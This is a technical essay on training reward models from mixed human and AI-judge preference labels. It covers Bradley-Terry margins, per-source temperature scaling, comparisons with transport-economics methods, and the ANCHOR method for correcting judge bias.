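Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove the bias. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), when labelers have different preferences, even with unlimited comparisons the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by the Borda rule, which orders them by their average win rate against the alternatives. That ranking can differ from the order of their average value to the labelers.

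### What ranking accuracy misses

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so in the example where both sources label the same pairs, a model with a margin of 0.62 and one with a margin of 2.94 are equally accurate. Multiplying every score on coding prompts by 4.76 also leaves accuracy unchanged, because both responses in a test pair answer the same prompt.

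In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four public datasets with up to half of the labels flipped at random, to test how little accuracy responds to changes in the margins. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each model kept with 30% of the labels flipped.

| Training dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
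| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

With 30% of labels flipped, the win rate they imply can't exceed 70%, which corresponds to a margin of 0.85. Most models still kept more than 90% of their accuracy. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the predicted probabilities, which moved toward 50% as label noise increased but mostly stayed on the correct side of it.

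Heavier label noise can still hurt accuracy badly. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, flipped 40% of the labels in three datasets and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. Accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 64.4% for HH-RLHF, but from 83.9% to 60.6% for Skywork-Reward, a carefully filtered collection. Random flips make the right answer harder to learn. Adding a second, more consistent source of labels makes some margins larger without necessarily making any answer harder to learn, so the scale may change without a fall in accuracy.

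Accuracy can in principle detect a conflict of tastes, since the judge's influence then reverses some rankings, but only if the test labels come from people. On the pairs where 65% of people choose A and the judge chooses B 95% of the time, a model that sides with the judge matches 95% of the judge's labels and 35% of the human ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, its accuracy is 65%, while a model that sides with the human majority scores 35%. A developer who selects a model by its accuracy on a random sample of the pooled data would therefore choose the one that follows the judge.

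In the 65% example, accuracy on the crowd's labels is 65% whether the margin is 0.62 or 1.39, so the log loss on each source's labels is more informative. At the pooled margin of 1.39, the crowd's labels have an average loss of 0.708, worse than the 0.693 of a model that gives every response the same score. The judge's labels have a loss of 0.292, not far above their minimum of 0.199.

Calibration error is a similar check. It is computed by grouping predictions by confidence, σ(margin), and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Zeng and colleagues measured it on five sets of human labels covering helpfulness, harmlessness, general chat, web-based question answering and summarization. With a large enough starting model, pooling the five sets hardly reduced accuracy, but it typically worsened calibration on all of them.

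They then compared two reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa2. The one trained on the plain mixture had an accuracy of 72.40% and a calibration error of 0.0284, while the one trained with a loss that reweights the datasets had an accuracy of 72.32% and a calibration error of 0.0143. Each reward model then chose the best of four responses for training a language model. GPT-4 preferred the results from the better-calibrated reward model in 45% of comparisons and those from the other in 32%. Picking the best of four uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the margins can't have caused this directly. The two reward models must have ranked some of the new responses differently, even though their accuracy on the test pairs was nearly the same.

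### Margins measured by dataset

Shen and colleagues also found that some datasets produce more confident reward models than others, even with the same number of training examples. They measured confidence as the probability that 7-billion-parameter models assigned to the better responses in RewardBench. As they randomly flipped more labels, confidence fell toward 50% faster for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other datasets, until the datasets became indistinguishable. They suggest that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with.

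People labeled HH-RLHF and LMSYS, and an AI judge labeled UltraFeedback, so a higher β for the judge would produce this pattern. But the experiment was not designed to separate the effect of β from that of the quality gaps between responses. The responses in HH-RLHF come from one family of models, and Shen and colleagues found that the two responses in a pair are far more similar there than in UltraFeedback. LMSYS also contains more similar pairs than dissimilar ones, even though its responses come from many different models. Even a labeler with a constant β would be less decisive on such similar pairs.

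The style and subject of the responses also matter. UltraFeedback was the best training set for RewardBench's chat questions, and PKU-SafeRLHF was the best for its safety questions. A model can therefore produce large margins on the benchmark because its training data resembles the test, whether the labels came from humans or an AI.

Zeng and colleagues partly avoided this problem by applying models trained on different human datasets to the same harmlessness pairs. Four of the models had margin distributions of similar shape, but the means and variances of their reward values differed widely. Because every model scored the same pairs, the difficulty of those pairs can't explain the differences. However, the models had learned from different kinds of pairs, and the annotators may also have differed in consistency. The experiment involved no AI judge, so it shows that scales differ between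 datasets but not how much a judge adds to the difference.

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, found that reward models trained on HH-RLHF have margins clustered around zero. GPT-4 sorted a sample of the same pairs into four grades, from "distinctly superior" to "negligibly better/unsure", and its grades were well spread out. Qin and colleagues conclude that the reward models lack confidence and should learn wider margins. But their baseline model was right on only 61% of HH-RLHF's test pairs, and a model that was 61% confident on every pair would have margins of 0.44. A well-calibrated model should therefore have small margins on these labels. GPT-4's grades rank the differences between responses, and this ranking need not match how often people would agree with GPT-4.

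*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of datasets for preference optimization, scored the chosen and rejected responses in each dataset with a single outside reward model. Because all the datasets are scored on the same scale, a larger average gap indicates that the pairs are easier to tell apart, at least for that model. It does not show how consistent the original labelers were. Comparing these gaps with the margins of models trained on each dataset would begin to separate labeler consistency from how easy the pairs are to tell apart, but the study did not train reward models for that purpose.

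Khorasani and colleagues tried to learn a noise scale for each prompt from graded human preferences. The fitted scale can reflect annotation uncertainty, task difficulty, unclear instructions or errors in the models used to estimate it, and they do not claim to have isolated labeler noise. The same caution applies to a scale estimated for a whole dataset.

The strongest test would give the same pairs to a crowd and a judge, train one reward model on each set of labels, and compare the two models' margins. None of the studies above did this, so the size of the effect in real training data is an inference from the repeat-agreement figures and the formula, with some support from the differences in confidence that Shen and colleagues observed.

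### Whether the larger margins are deserved

A defender of plain pooling could reply that consistent labels should produce larger margins. If a source's labels are reliable, the reward model should be more confident about them, and the language model should learn more from them than from labels barely better than chance. It is common to treat margins as a measure of confidence. *WildReward* (2026), for instance, tests whether accuracy rises with the margin, after converting margins into probabilities with a single multiplier and offset fitted on half of the data.

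Some evidence suggests that margins learned from human labels carry information about which pairs are clear. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on human labels, measured its margin on each of 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, and had GPT-4 judge each pair 12 times. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest margins, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40%, and its verdicts split between 6–6 and 9–3 on nearly as many. In the fifth with the largest margins, it was unanimous on more than half, and those unanimous verdicts matched the human label 83% of the time.

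Zhang and colleagues found that clear pairs also make better training data. They selected half of the HH-RLHF pairs, choosing ones on which the reward model's loss stayed low throughout training. They then used GPT-4, rather than people, to compare the language models' answers with reference answers. When the reward model was trained on the selected half, the language model optimized with it won 41% of comparisons on helpfulness and 64% on harmlessness. When the reward model was trained on all the pairs, the figures were 32% and 40%.

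Both findings concern differences between pairs from one source, so they do not show that a pair deserves a larger margin because a more consistent source labeled it. In a mixed dataset, selecting pairs by loss or margin would automatically favor the judge's labels. In the running example, the judge's labels have an average loss of 0.20 at their best-fitting margins and the crowd's have 0.65, even if the quality gaps are identical. A filter meant to remove noise could therefore remove the human labels.

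The reply also assumes that a consistent verdict is likely to be correct. If the reward model is meant to predict what people prefer, a margin of 2.94 is right only when about 95% of people would choose the higher-scoring response, and the judge's agreement with itself can't establish that. In Driss and colleagues' comparison with Arena votes, Gemini 3 Flash matched 68% of users' choices, which would justify an average margin of about 0.76. The right margin for an individual pair could be much larger or smaller, but a judge that nearly always repeats its verdict will produce far larger margins on average.

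Shen and colleagues' calibration results suggest that margins can grow too large on consistent labels. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback had a calibration error of 0.183 on RewardBench, which fell to 0.086 when 30% of the training labels were flipped at random. With the unaltered labels, the model was more confident than its accuracy on new pairs justified. This doesn't mean that adding noise makes a better reward model, because a useless model that gives every pair a probability of 50% also has no calibration error under their measure.

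Human labels don't guarantee sensible margins either. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models that output a single score give similar margins to pairs that annotators agree on and pairs that they disagree on. In the idealized calculation, by contrast, a pair that splits annotators always gets a small margin. A network that sees one hard label per pair may be unable to tell which pairs divide annotators.

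How far to trust the judge's labels also depends on why the crowd is split. If 65% of people pick A and the rest misread the question, a careful reader would nearly always pick A, and the judge's 95% is the better guide. If the other 35% really prefer B, a margin of 2.94 trains the language model to almost never give an answer that about a third of its users want.

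## A separate temperature for each dataset

Some of the judge's larger margins come from its consistency rather than from larger differences in quality. Training can allow for this if it keeps track of who labeled each pair, and it needs only one extra number per source. Both sources share the reward r, and each source s has its own inverse temperature:

P(s prefers A to B) = σ(β_s · (r(A) − r(B)))

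In the running example, with β = 1 for the crowd and β = 4.76 for the judge, a single margin of 0.62 gives both the crowd's 65% and the judge's 95%.

### Training with the extra parameter

The developer still has to fix one β to set the unit of the scores. Setting the human β to 1 makes each margin equal to the log-odds that a person prefers the response. The judge's value, β_J, then measures the judge's consistency as a multiple of people's.

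Human-labeled pairs keep the ordinary loss. For a pair that the judge labeled, the loss is

−log σ(β_J · (r(winner) − r(loser)))

The optimizer adjusts b = log β_J together with the network's weights. Training can start from b = 0, where the method is the same as plain pooling. If m is the winner's score minus the loser's, the slope of the loss with respect to b is −β_J · m · (1 − σ(β_J · m)). So b goes up when the judge picks the response that currently scores higher, and down when it picks the other one. After training, the developer discards both β values and scores new responses with r alone.

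In the earlier example with β = 1 for the crowd and β = 4 for the judge, plain pooling stretched small quality gaps more than large ones. With the correct β_J, the fitted margins equal the gaps, so they add up consistently. In direct preference optimization, β_J multiplies λ, so the same correction means using a larger λ on the judge's pairs.

Training the logarithm of β_J avoids a numerical problem. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) examines models of consumer choice in which one coefficient multiplies all the others, as β_J multiplies the margin here. The likelihood of such a model has saddle points where the multiplier is zero. If the multiplier starts with the wrong sign, it can drift toward zero during optimization while the other parameters grow without bound. Because e^b is always positive, β_J can't reach zero or change sign. The drawback is that the model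 can't represent a judge that reliably prefers the worse response.

### Slopes fitted after training

An option that takes less compute is to train on the pooled data as usual, freeze the network, and then fit one slope a_s per source, so that source s picks A with probability σ(a_s · margin). In the running example, the pooled margin is 1.39, so the crowd's slope is 0.45 and the judge's is 2.12. The ratio of these slopes, 4.76, shows the mismatch.

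Fitting a separate temperature to each dataset after training doesn't repair the pooled reward model, because its scores stay the same. In the example with β values of 1 and 4, recovering the crowd's margin means multiplying the pooled margin by 0.40 at a gap of 0.1 and by 0.85 at a gap of 4, so no single slope works. A slope also can't undo the judge's influence on which features the reward model scores highly.

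The slopes can also fail to reveal the mismatch. If the crowd labeled only writing prompts and the judge only coding prompts, the pooled model fits each source's labels, with margins of 0.62 and 2.94. Both slopes then equal 1, although the scales differ by a factor of 4.76.

### How transport economists pooled two kinds of choice

Researchers who forecast travel faced much the same problem decades ago. They had records of trips people had made, which economists call revealed preferences, and survey answers about hypothetical trips, called stated preferences. The records showed real decisions but covered only options that already existed. Surveys could cover a railway nobody had built yet, but people don't always do what they say they will.

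Ben-Akiva and Morikawa proposed fitting one model to both in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), with explicit allowance for biases and random errors in the survey answers. Morikawa and Ben-Akiva then used the combination to forecast intercity rail travel with Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*. Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, explain how it works. If the noise has variance var(ε₁) in the first dataset and var(ε₂) in the second, they define a scale factor θ by

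θ² = var(ε₁) / var(ε₂)

and multiply the second dataset's utilities by θ. Since β is one over the spread of the noise, θ is β₂ / β₁, which is β_J when the human β is 1. Surveys shut out many of the uncontrolled influences on a real trip, so economists usually expect their answers to be less noisy and to have the higher scale. The survey thus corresponds to the AI judge.

The two datasets need not have every attribute in common. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of High-Speed Railway System on Inter-city Travel Behavior in Vietnam*, combined past trips with stated choices about a proposed line. Their utilities have the form

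Actual trips: w·x + a·u

Stated choices: μ · (w·x + c·z)

Here x contains the attributes found in both datasets, u and z contain those specific to one dataset, and μ is the relative scale. A reward model could include a bias term for an AI judge in the same way.

Bradley and Daly describe two consequences of ignoring the scale. Noisy observations get too much weight, which can bias the coefficients. The model's predictions also become too sensitive or not sensitive enough when the noise in the data differs from the noise in the setting where analysts apply the model. The second problem arises when a developer trains a language model against scores with inflated margins.

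Their own example shows that the first problem can be large. About 300 Stockholm bus commuters ranked nine versions of a bus service. Bradley and Daly treated each ranking as a series of choices, first the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on, and gave each position its own scale factor. With the first choice fixed at 1, the factor fell to 0.73 for the second choice and 0.24 for the eighth, so people ranked the options they disliked much less carefully. Without the scale factors, a 20% fare increase mattered more than having to change buses (0.95 against 0.56). With them, having to change buses mattered slightly more (1.52 against 1.43). When Bradley and Daly ran the method on simulated rankings with constant noise, none of the scale factors differed significantly from 1.

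### Telling scale from taste

If two sources have the same preferences, one scale factor should explain every difference between them. Suppose the crowd picks A 65% of the time on one kind of pair and the judge picks it 95% of the time, which gives β_J = 4.76. On another kind, where the crowd picks A 80% of the time, the judge should then pick it 99.9% of the time. If the judge picks it only 90% of the time, β_J is 1.58 for those pairs, so no single value fits both kinds.

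Bradley and Daly ran a test of this sort on the bus rankings. In the service-level experiment, the seven scale factors improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 88. Fitting separate preferences for each position improved it by a further 175, with 36 more parameters. Both gains were significant. People's preferences, as well as their care, therefore seemed to change as they went down the ranking. In the simulated rankings, where noise was the only effect, separate preferences gave no significant improvement.

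Swait and Louviere explain why such tests are needed. Two datasets with identical preferences can produce coefficients of different sizes, so comparing the coefficients directly doesn't show whether tastes differ. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes a stronger claim by some researchers, that much of the apparent variation in consumers' tastes is purely a scale effect, with some people choosing more randomly than others. The paper builds a model that allows for differences in both taste and scale.

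Davis, Burton and Kragt cite a 2012 paper by Hess and Rose, which warns that the data may not separate the two kinds of variation even when a model includes both. In his later paper, Hess gives an example of two models that predict exactly the same choices. In one, people with high incomes care less about cost. In the other, they care more about travel time and transfers and also choose more noisily. No amount of data can distinguish the two models.

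The same ambiguity applies to an AI judge. A judge that gives accuracy less weight than people do makes the same choices as a judge that gives everything else more weight and is noisier. A shared reward assumes that the judge and people use the same weights, so β_J absorbs as much of any real difference as a single number can.

### What ties the two scales together

Fixing the human β at 1 sets the overall unit, but the data may still not determine β_J. Suppose again that the crowd labeled only writing prompts and the judge only coding prompts, and that the network can score the two domains independently. For any β_J, the network can set the coding margin to 2.94 / β_J and predict the judge's 95% exactly.

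| β_J | Coding margin | Predicted judge win rate | Effect on the odds at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 95% | × 19 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 95% | × 4.4 |
| 4.76 | 0.62 | 95% | × 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 95% | × 1.3 |

The loss is the same in every row, but the scores have very different effects on a language model trained against them. Incidental features of training will then determine β_J. For example, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes small scores more likely, so it tends to push β_J up for reasons unrelated to the judge.

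Shared structure can remove the ambiguity. According to Bradley and Daly, Ben-Akiva and Morikawa's procedure can estimate the relative scale if the datasets have at least two coefficients in common. With only one, a scale factor can reconcile any two estimates, so the data can't contradict it, whereas with two, the same factor has to fit both coefficients. A small reward model with a few named features would easily meet this condition. A large neural network has no such fixed coefficients, and it is hard to know in advance how far its shared internal features tie the two domains together.

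Wang, Wang and Zhao (2019), in *Multitask Learning Deep Neural Networks to Combine Revealed and Stated Preference Data*, faced this problem when they trained neural networks on Singapore data about actual trips and hypothetical trips that included self-driving cars. The networks have layers shared by both datasets, then separate layers for each, and a learned temperature T that divides the outputs for the hypothetical trips. Doubling both T and the outputs of the last layer for those trips would leave every prediction unchanged, so only the penalties on the weights can determine T. The networks were about 5% more accurate than the standard economic models, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of this gain to flexible sharing between datasets. The gain is weak evidence about whether T is right, because changing T doesn't change which option gets the highest probability.

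The most direct solution is an anchor set of pairs that both people and the judge label. The network then has to give each pair one margin for both sources. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, show the value of such overlap in economics, where it means having survey answers and later decisions from the same people. They assume only that the same hidden traits drive stated and actual choices, not that stated choices are a scaled copy of actual ones. Their method can recover the average effect of a factor such as poor health on people's decisions from matched data, but can only place bounds on it from unmatched data.

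An anchor set has to be fairly large. Suppose it contains 100 similar pairs, each labeled once by a person and once by the judge, with win rates of 65% and 95%. The estimate of β_J is then 4.76, with a standard error of about 1.8. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.6. Most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels, because the measurement error is larger relative to the crowd's margin than to the judge's. If the judge always picked the response that people preferred overall, the estimate would be infinite.

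The pairs should also resemble the rest of the training data. Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring paid annotators with "golden questions" whose answers are highly certain and whose format matches ordinary questions. Such questions help catch careless workers but may give a misleading β. In a Dutch railway survey that Bradley and Daly analyzed, each person first compared two train services, one clearly better than the other, and then made a series of less obvious comparisons. The scale factor for the first choice was 3.4 times that for the second. It then mostly declined, to about 0.36 by the twelfth and thirteenth choices, and Bradley and Daly had predicted such a decline as people tired. Human consistency can therefore vary with the difficulty of the pair and the length of the session, and a single β for a whole dataset averages over that variation.

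### A correct temperature gives the judge more influence

With β_J set correctly, the reward is on the human scale, but the judge's tastes gain influence. This follows from the same feature-weight calculation as for plain pooling, except that the slope of the loss for source s now has an extra factor of β_s in front. With small gaps and the same mix of pairs from both sources, the slopes cancel when

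n_H β_H (β_H v − β_H w_H) + n_J β_J (β_J v − β_J w_J) = 0

Solving for v, the reward model's weights, gives a weighted average of the two sources' tastes, in which the judge's share is

n_J β_J² / (n_J β_J² + n_H β_H²)

The judge's share depends on β_J under plain pooling and on β_J² with separate temperatures. If the judge is three times as consistent as the crowd and both supply equal numbers of labels, separate temperatures raise its share from 75% to 90%, and the same judge would have a 50% share even if it supplied only a tenth of the labels.

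A developer might instead train with a value b for the judge that differs from the true β_J. If the human β is 1, the judge's share is then n_J b β_J / (n_J b β_J + n_H). The table applies this formula to the earlier example, in which the crowd's preferences depend only on accuracy and the judge's preferences, with a true β_J of 3, depend only on length.

| Value of β_J used in training | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Judge's share |
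|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 1 (plain pooling) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 75% |
| 3 (correct) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 95% |

With the correct value of β_J, a more accurate answer scores higher than a longer one only if its lead in accuracy is more than nine times the other's lead in length. Under plain pooling, the lead in accuracy only has to be more than three times as large. Giving both sources equal influence would require β_J = 1/3, which treats the judge as noisier than the crowd.

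The square makes sense statistically if both sources have the same tastes. A more consistent labeler's choices contain more information about the weights, and Bradley and Daly recommend that noisy observations count for less. If the tastes differ, the square still gives more influence to the more consistent source, whether or not it represents what people want.

The formula overstates the effect for large margins. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fit a reward together with a β for each worker, and their reward update weights each comparison by β²κ. Here κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η), where η is β times the current margin, so κ is about 1/4 when η is near zero and shrinks as η grows. At a margin of 1, a judge with β = 3 gets 5.9 times the weight of a person with β = 1, compared with nine times for margins near zero.

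### Human disagreement mistaken for noise

The other failure appears when training estimates β_J from the same data as the reward. Shejole and colleagues' method shows how it happens. Their algorithm alternates between two calculations. With the scores held fixed, it sets each worker's β to

β_s = Σd / (2 Σκd²)

where d is the score of the response the worker picked minus the score of the other one, and the sums run over that worker's comparisons. With every β held fixed, it then solves a set of linear equations for the scores and repeats.

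If a worker's picks agree with the current scores, the d values are mostly positive and β is high. If the picks go against the scores about as often as with them, the sum is close to zero and so is β. The formula doesn't distinguish a person who clicks at random from one who carefully applies different standards. When a judge supplies most of the information about the scores, people who disagree with it therefore look noisy.

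A worked example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the crowd cares only about accuracy, with β = 1. The judge gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and length a weight of 0.8, with β = 3, and both supply equal numbers of labels. For small gaps, the lowest loss gives these results:

| Training method | β_J | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Accuracy ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | 1 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
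| Correct β_J, held fixed | 3 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| β_J learned with the reward | 4.66 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

The last column is 0.75 for the judge alone. The learned β_J is 4.66 instead of 3 because the method treats the crowd's indifference to length as inconsistency. This reduces the crowd's influence and moves the reward even closer to the judge's preferences.

If the crowd's labels depend only on accuracy and the judge's only on length, β_J has no finite best value. The loss keeps falling as the reward comes to depend only on length, the scores shrink toward zero and β_J grows. In the limit, the model treats the human labels as random. If there are more than nine human labels for every judge label (nine is the square of the judge's β), the reward instead follows accuracy alone and β_J falls to zero.

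Shejole and colleagues' convergence theorem depends on the same condition. It bounds how far each step of their algorithm can land from the best solution. The bound is larger the further the data are from a table in which every worker's preferences are one shared set of scores multiplied by that worker's β, and differences in taste increase this distance.

A developer can estimate β_J separately by training a reward model on the human labels alone, measuring how steeply the judge's choices on the anchor set follow that model's margins, and holding β_J at that value during joint training. The judge's labels then can't affect the scores used to measure its consistency. The 90% share in the threefold example remains, however, because it arises even when β_J is correct.

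### Experiments with fitted and assumed values

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether getting β right matters. They used small grid worlds where the reward depends on the colors of the squares. Simulated people gave three kinds of feedback: comparing two routes, demonstrating a route, and stopping a robot partway. The researchers first asked each simulated person for feedback on four known rewards, five times each, and fitted β to the answers. They then learned an unknown reward from five more answers, using the fitted β, the common default of 1, or the true value.

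When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β gave much better rewards than the default and did about as well as the true value. Overestimating β did a lot of damage, but underestimating it did little.

When the assumed β is high, each mistake counts as strong evidence against the true reward. Suppose one option is truly better by 1 and the person picks the other. Under the true reward, the probability of that choice is 27% if the assumed β is 1 and 1.8% if it is 4. A rival reward that rates the two options equally gives it 50% in both cases. A single mistake therefore favors the rival by a factor of 1.9 at β = 1 and 28 at β = 4. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also argue that underestimating β is harmless when the person never makes mistakes. Their proof of this compares rewards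 only by the score of the chosen option and ignores the alternatives, so the simulations support the claim better.

They advise erring toward a low β. In a mixed reward model, a β_J that is too low limits the judge's influence over the learned tastes but leaves its margins too large relative to the human ones. The experiments that established the asymmetry used a single source of feedback, so they could not have shown this mismatch in scale.

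Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, such as attending only to immediate rewards. Fitting β improved the result for two of the three biases in their main comparison but not for people who were too optimistic about good outcomes. Even where fitting β helped, it often did much worse than a method given the exact form of the bias. A lower β makes the learner draw weaker conclusions from biased feedback but doesn't correct the bias.

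The method can learn one reward from different kinds of feedback, much as a reward model would learn one from human and AI labels. In a study with seven people, the controls were designed to slip so that demonstrations were hard to give, while comparisons were easy. Fitting a separate β for each kind of feedback improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons. It helped most when the system chose which kind of feedback to request next.

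Shejole and colleagues tested their method on two public collections of human comparisons. In one, 4,091 workers judged which of two people in photographs was older. In the other, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows how often each method ordered pairs of items correctly, according to the people's real ages or the passages' official reading levels. CrowdBT is an older method that assumes workers sometimes reverse the correct preference, roughly at random.

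| Method | Photographs | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no worker differences | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Separate β for each worker | 79.21% | 69.59% |
| CrowdBT | 79.17% | 70.02% |

The gains are small, and neither way of modeling noise is better on both datasets. There may have been little to gain on the photograph data because its creators had already removed workers who failed test questions. Shejole and colleagues also added artificial bad workers, up to 44% of the total, who clicked at random, always chose one side, or deliberately reversed their answers. The ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking then became much worse, while the ranking with a β for each worker and two similar methods held up best.

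Model parameters are also much easier to identify from these datasets than from typical reward-model data, which has only one comparison per response. Each photograph appears in about 55 comparisons and each passage in about 50, so many workers judge the same items. A mixed dataset does have one advantage, since it has only two β values to estimate and thousands of labels for each.

### Tests on language-model rewards

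None of these experiments trained a language-model reward model on a mixture of human and AI labels. Shejole and colleagues leave reinforcement learning from human feedback to future work, and Ghosal and colleagues' additional tests used a simulated driving task. Liu and colleagues' model for monitoring and paying annotators comes closer, because it covers preference labels for language models. Zhou and colleagues give each AI judge its own sensitivity, but they do so to rank finished models rather than to train a reward model.

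A direct test would be to train the same network with and without β_J on a mixed dataset that includes an anchor set, then compare the log loss on new human labels. Ranking accuracy alone would be a poor substitute, and could even fall if the correct β_J gave the judge's preferences more weight. The comparison would therefore need to report both metrics.

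## Correcting judge bias with human labels

A dataset-specific temperature is a positive multiplier, so it can't reverse a judge's preferences. On the pairs where 65% of people choose A and the judge chooses B 95% of the time, the log-odds of choosing A are 0.62 for people and −2.94 for the judge, so no positive β_J can turn one into the other.

A bias can also be impossible to correct with a single temperature even if it doesn't reverse every verdict. Suppose a judge's log-odds are twice the human margin, plus 2 if response A is longer and minus 2 if it is shorter. On pairs where people choose A 65% of the time, this judge picks A 96% of the time when A is longer and 32% of the time when A is shorter. Matching those rates would take a β_J of 5.2 when A is longer and −1.2 when A is shorter.

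### A separate term for the judge's tastes

To model such a judge, a developer can keep one shared reward r and add a bias function ψ to the judge's formula only:

People's log-odds for A: r(A) − r(B)

Judge's log-odds for A: c · (r(A) − r(B)) + ψ(A) − ψ(B)

The sensitivity c replaces β_J. The function ψ gives each response a bonus or penalty for qualities that the judge weights more or less heavily than people do. After training, the developer discards c and ψ and scores new responses with r.

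In an example from the last section, the crowd cares only about accuracy, with β = 1. The judge has β = 3 and weights accuracy at 0.6 and length at 0.8, so its log-odds rise by 1.8 per unit of accuracy and 2.4 per unit of length. If the bias term ψ can depend on length, the fit can reproduce both sources' choices exactly, with c = 1.8, a length bonus of 2.4 and a reward that counts only accuracy. Learning β_J without the bias term produced a reward that gave length more weight than accuracy.

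The drawback is that the judge's labels no longer help determine the reward's weight on length, because ψ can offset any change in that weight. Only the human labels can determine it.

### How ANCHOR fits the two terms

Zhou and colleagues use this structure in a method called ANCHOR, which estimates where a newly released chatbot would rank among older ones according to human voters, before anyone has voted on it. Each chatbot i has a single score θ_i on the human scale. When judge m compares responses from chatbots i and j, with measured features x_i and x_j, its log-odds for i are

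c_m · (θ_i − θ_j) + ψ_m(x_i) − ψ_m(x_j)

The features can include length, formatting and numerical representations of the text. The bias is one response's term minus the other's, so it changes sign when the responses swap places. A preference for whichever response comes first does not change sign, so the formula does not include it unless display position is one of the features.

ANCHOR first fits the older chatbots' scores to human comparisons alone, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With those scores fixed, it fits c_m and ψ_m for each judge to that judge's comparisons of the same chatbots. Finally, it fixes c_m and ψ_m as well and fits the new chatbot's score to the judges' verdicts on that chatbot.

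ANCHOR's last step corrects for errors in the earlier ones. For each comparison, it computes the residual, which is the actual outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted win probability. It then adds a weighted sum of the residuals to the estimate, with weights chosen so that small errors in the human scores, sensitivities and bias functions cancel out. To keep overfitting from biasing the correction, it splits the data into parts and computes each residual from a model fitted to the other parts.

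The method needs human comparisons that link all the older chatbots, directly or through one another. The score gaps also have to vary separately from the features. If better chatbots always wrote longer answers in proportion to their lead, the fit could not distinguish a judge that rewards quality from one that rewards length. The new chatbot's responses have to fall within the range of features in the responses the judges have already rated, and each judge has to behave as it did before.

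### ANCHOR on real votes

Zhou and colleagues tested ANCHOR on votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. They collected verdicts from ten AI judges on the same response pairs. After removing ties and duplicates, they had 211,209 comparisons among 20 chatbots, 23,284 of them made by humans. They treated each chatbot in turn as new, hid its human votes, and estimated its score from the verdicts of seven judges. The reference scores came from the human votes on all 20 chatbots.

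| Measure | ANCHOR | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the score (root mean square) | 0.182 | 0.287 |
| Average error in rank position | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Largest error in rank position | 2 | 3 |

Plain pooling, which fits a single Bradley-Terry model to human and judge comparisons, had the lowest score error of ANCHOR's competitors. Its error of 0.287 would shift the predicted win rate in an even match from 50% to 57.1%, while ANCHOR's error of 0.182 would shift it to about 54.5%. On rank position, ANCHOR was compared with an earlier method that uses a different correction. ANCHOR placed five chatbots more accurately than that method, twelve equally well and three less accurately.

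ANCHOR's 95% confidence intervals were about half as wide as pooling's (0.367 against 0.738), but they contained the reference score for only 14 of the 20 chatbots, compared with 15 for pooling. A 95% interval should contain the true score about 19 times in 20. Some of the misses may come from error in the reference scores, which are themselves estimates, because the intervals don't account for that error.

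The intervals did better in simulations, containing the true score about 95% of the time when the data followed ANCHOR's assumptions. The simulated judges had sensitivities between 0.5 and 2, so some were less responsive to quality than people are. With 8,000 comparisons of older chatbots and 500 judge verdicts on the new one, ANCHOR's typical error was 0.095, compared with 0.177 when 150 human votes on the new chatbot were collected instead.

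The assumptions matter most when a judge has a bias that the features miss. In another experiment, the judges preferred longer responses but the features did not include length. The estimated scores mostly kept the chatbots in the right order relative to one another, but the new chatbot's position among the older ones, whose scores came from people, was systematically wrong. A developer who checked only the order of the judge-based scores would have missed the problem.

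### Why more judge labels can't fix the human scale

If every human score θ doubled and every judge's sensitivity c_m halved, c_m · (θ_i − θ_j) would stay the same, and so would the probability of every judge verdict. Judge labels therefore contain no information about the overall unit of the human scale, however many there are. Zhou and colleagues show that the variance of a typical estimate has one part that shrinks with the number of human comparisons and another that shrinks with the number of judge comparisons. Once judge labels are plentiful, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of human comparisons.

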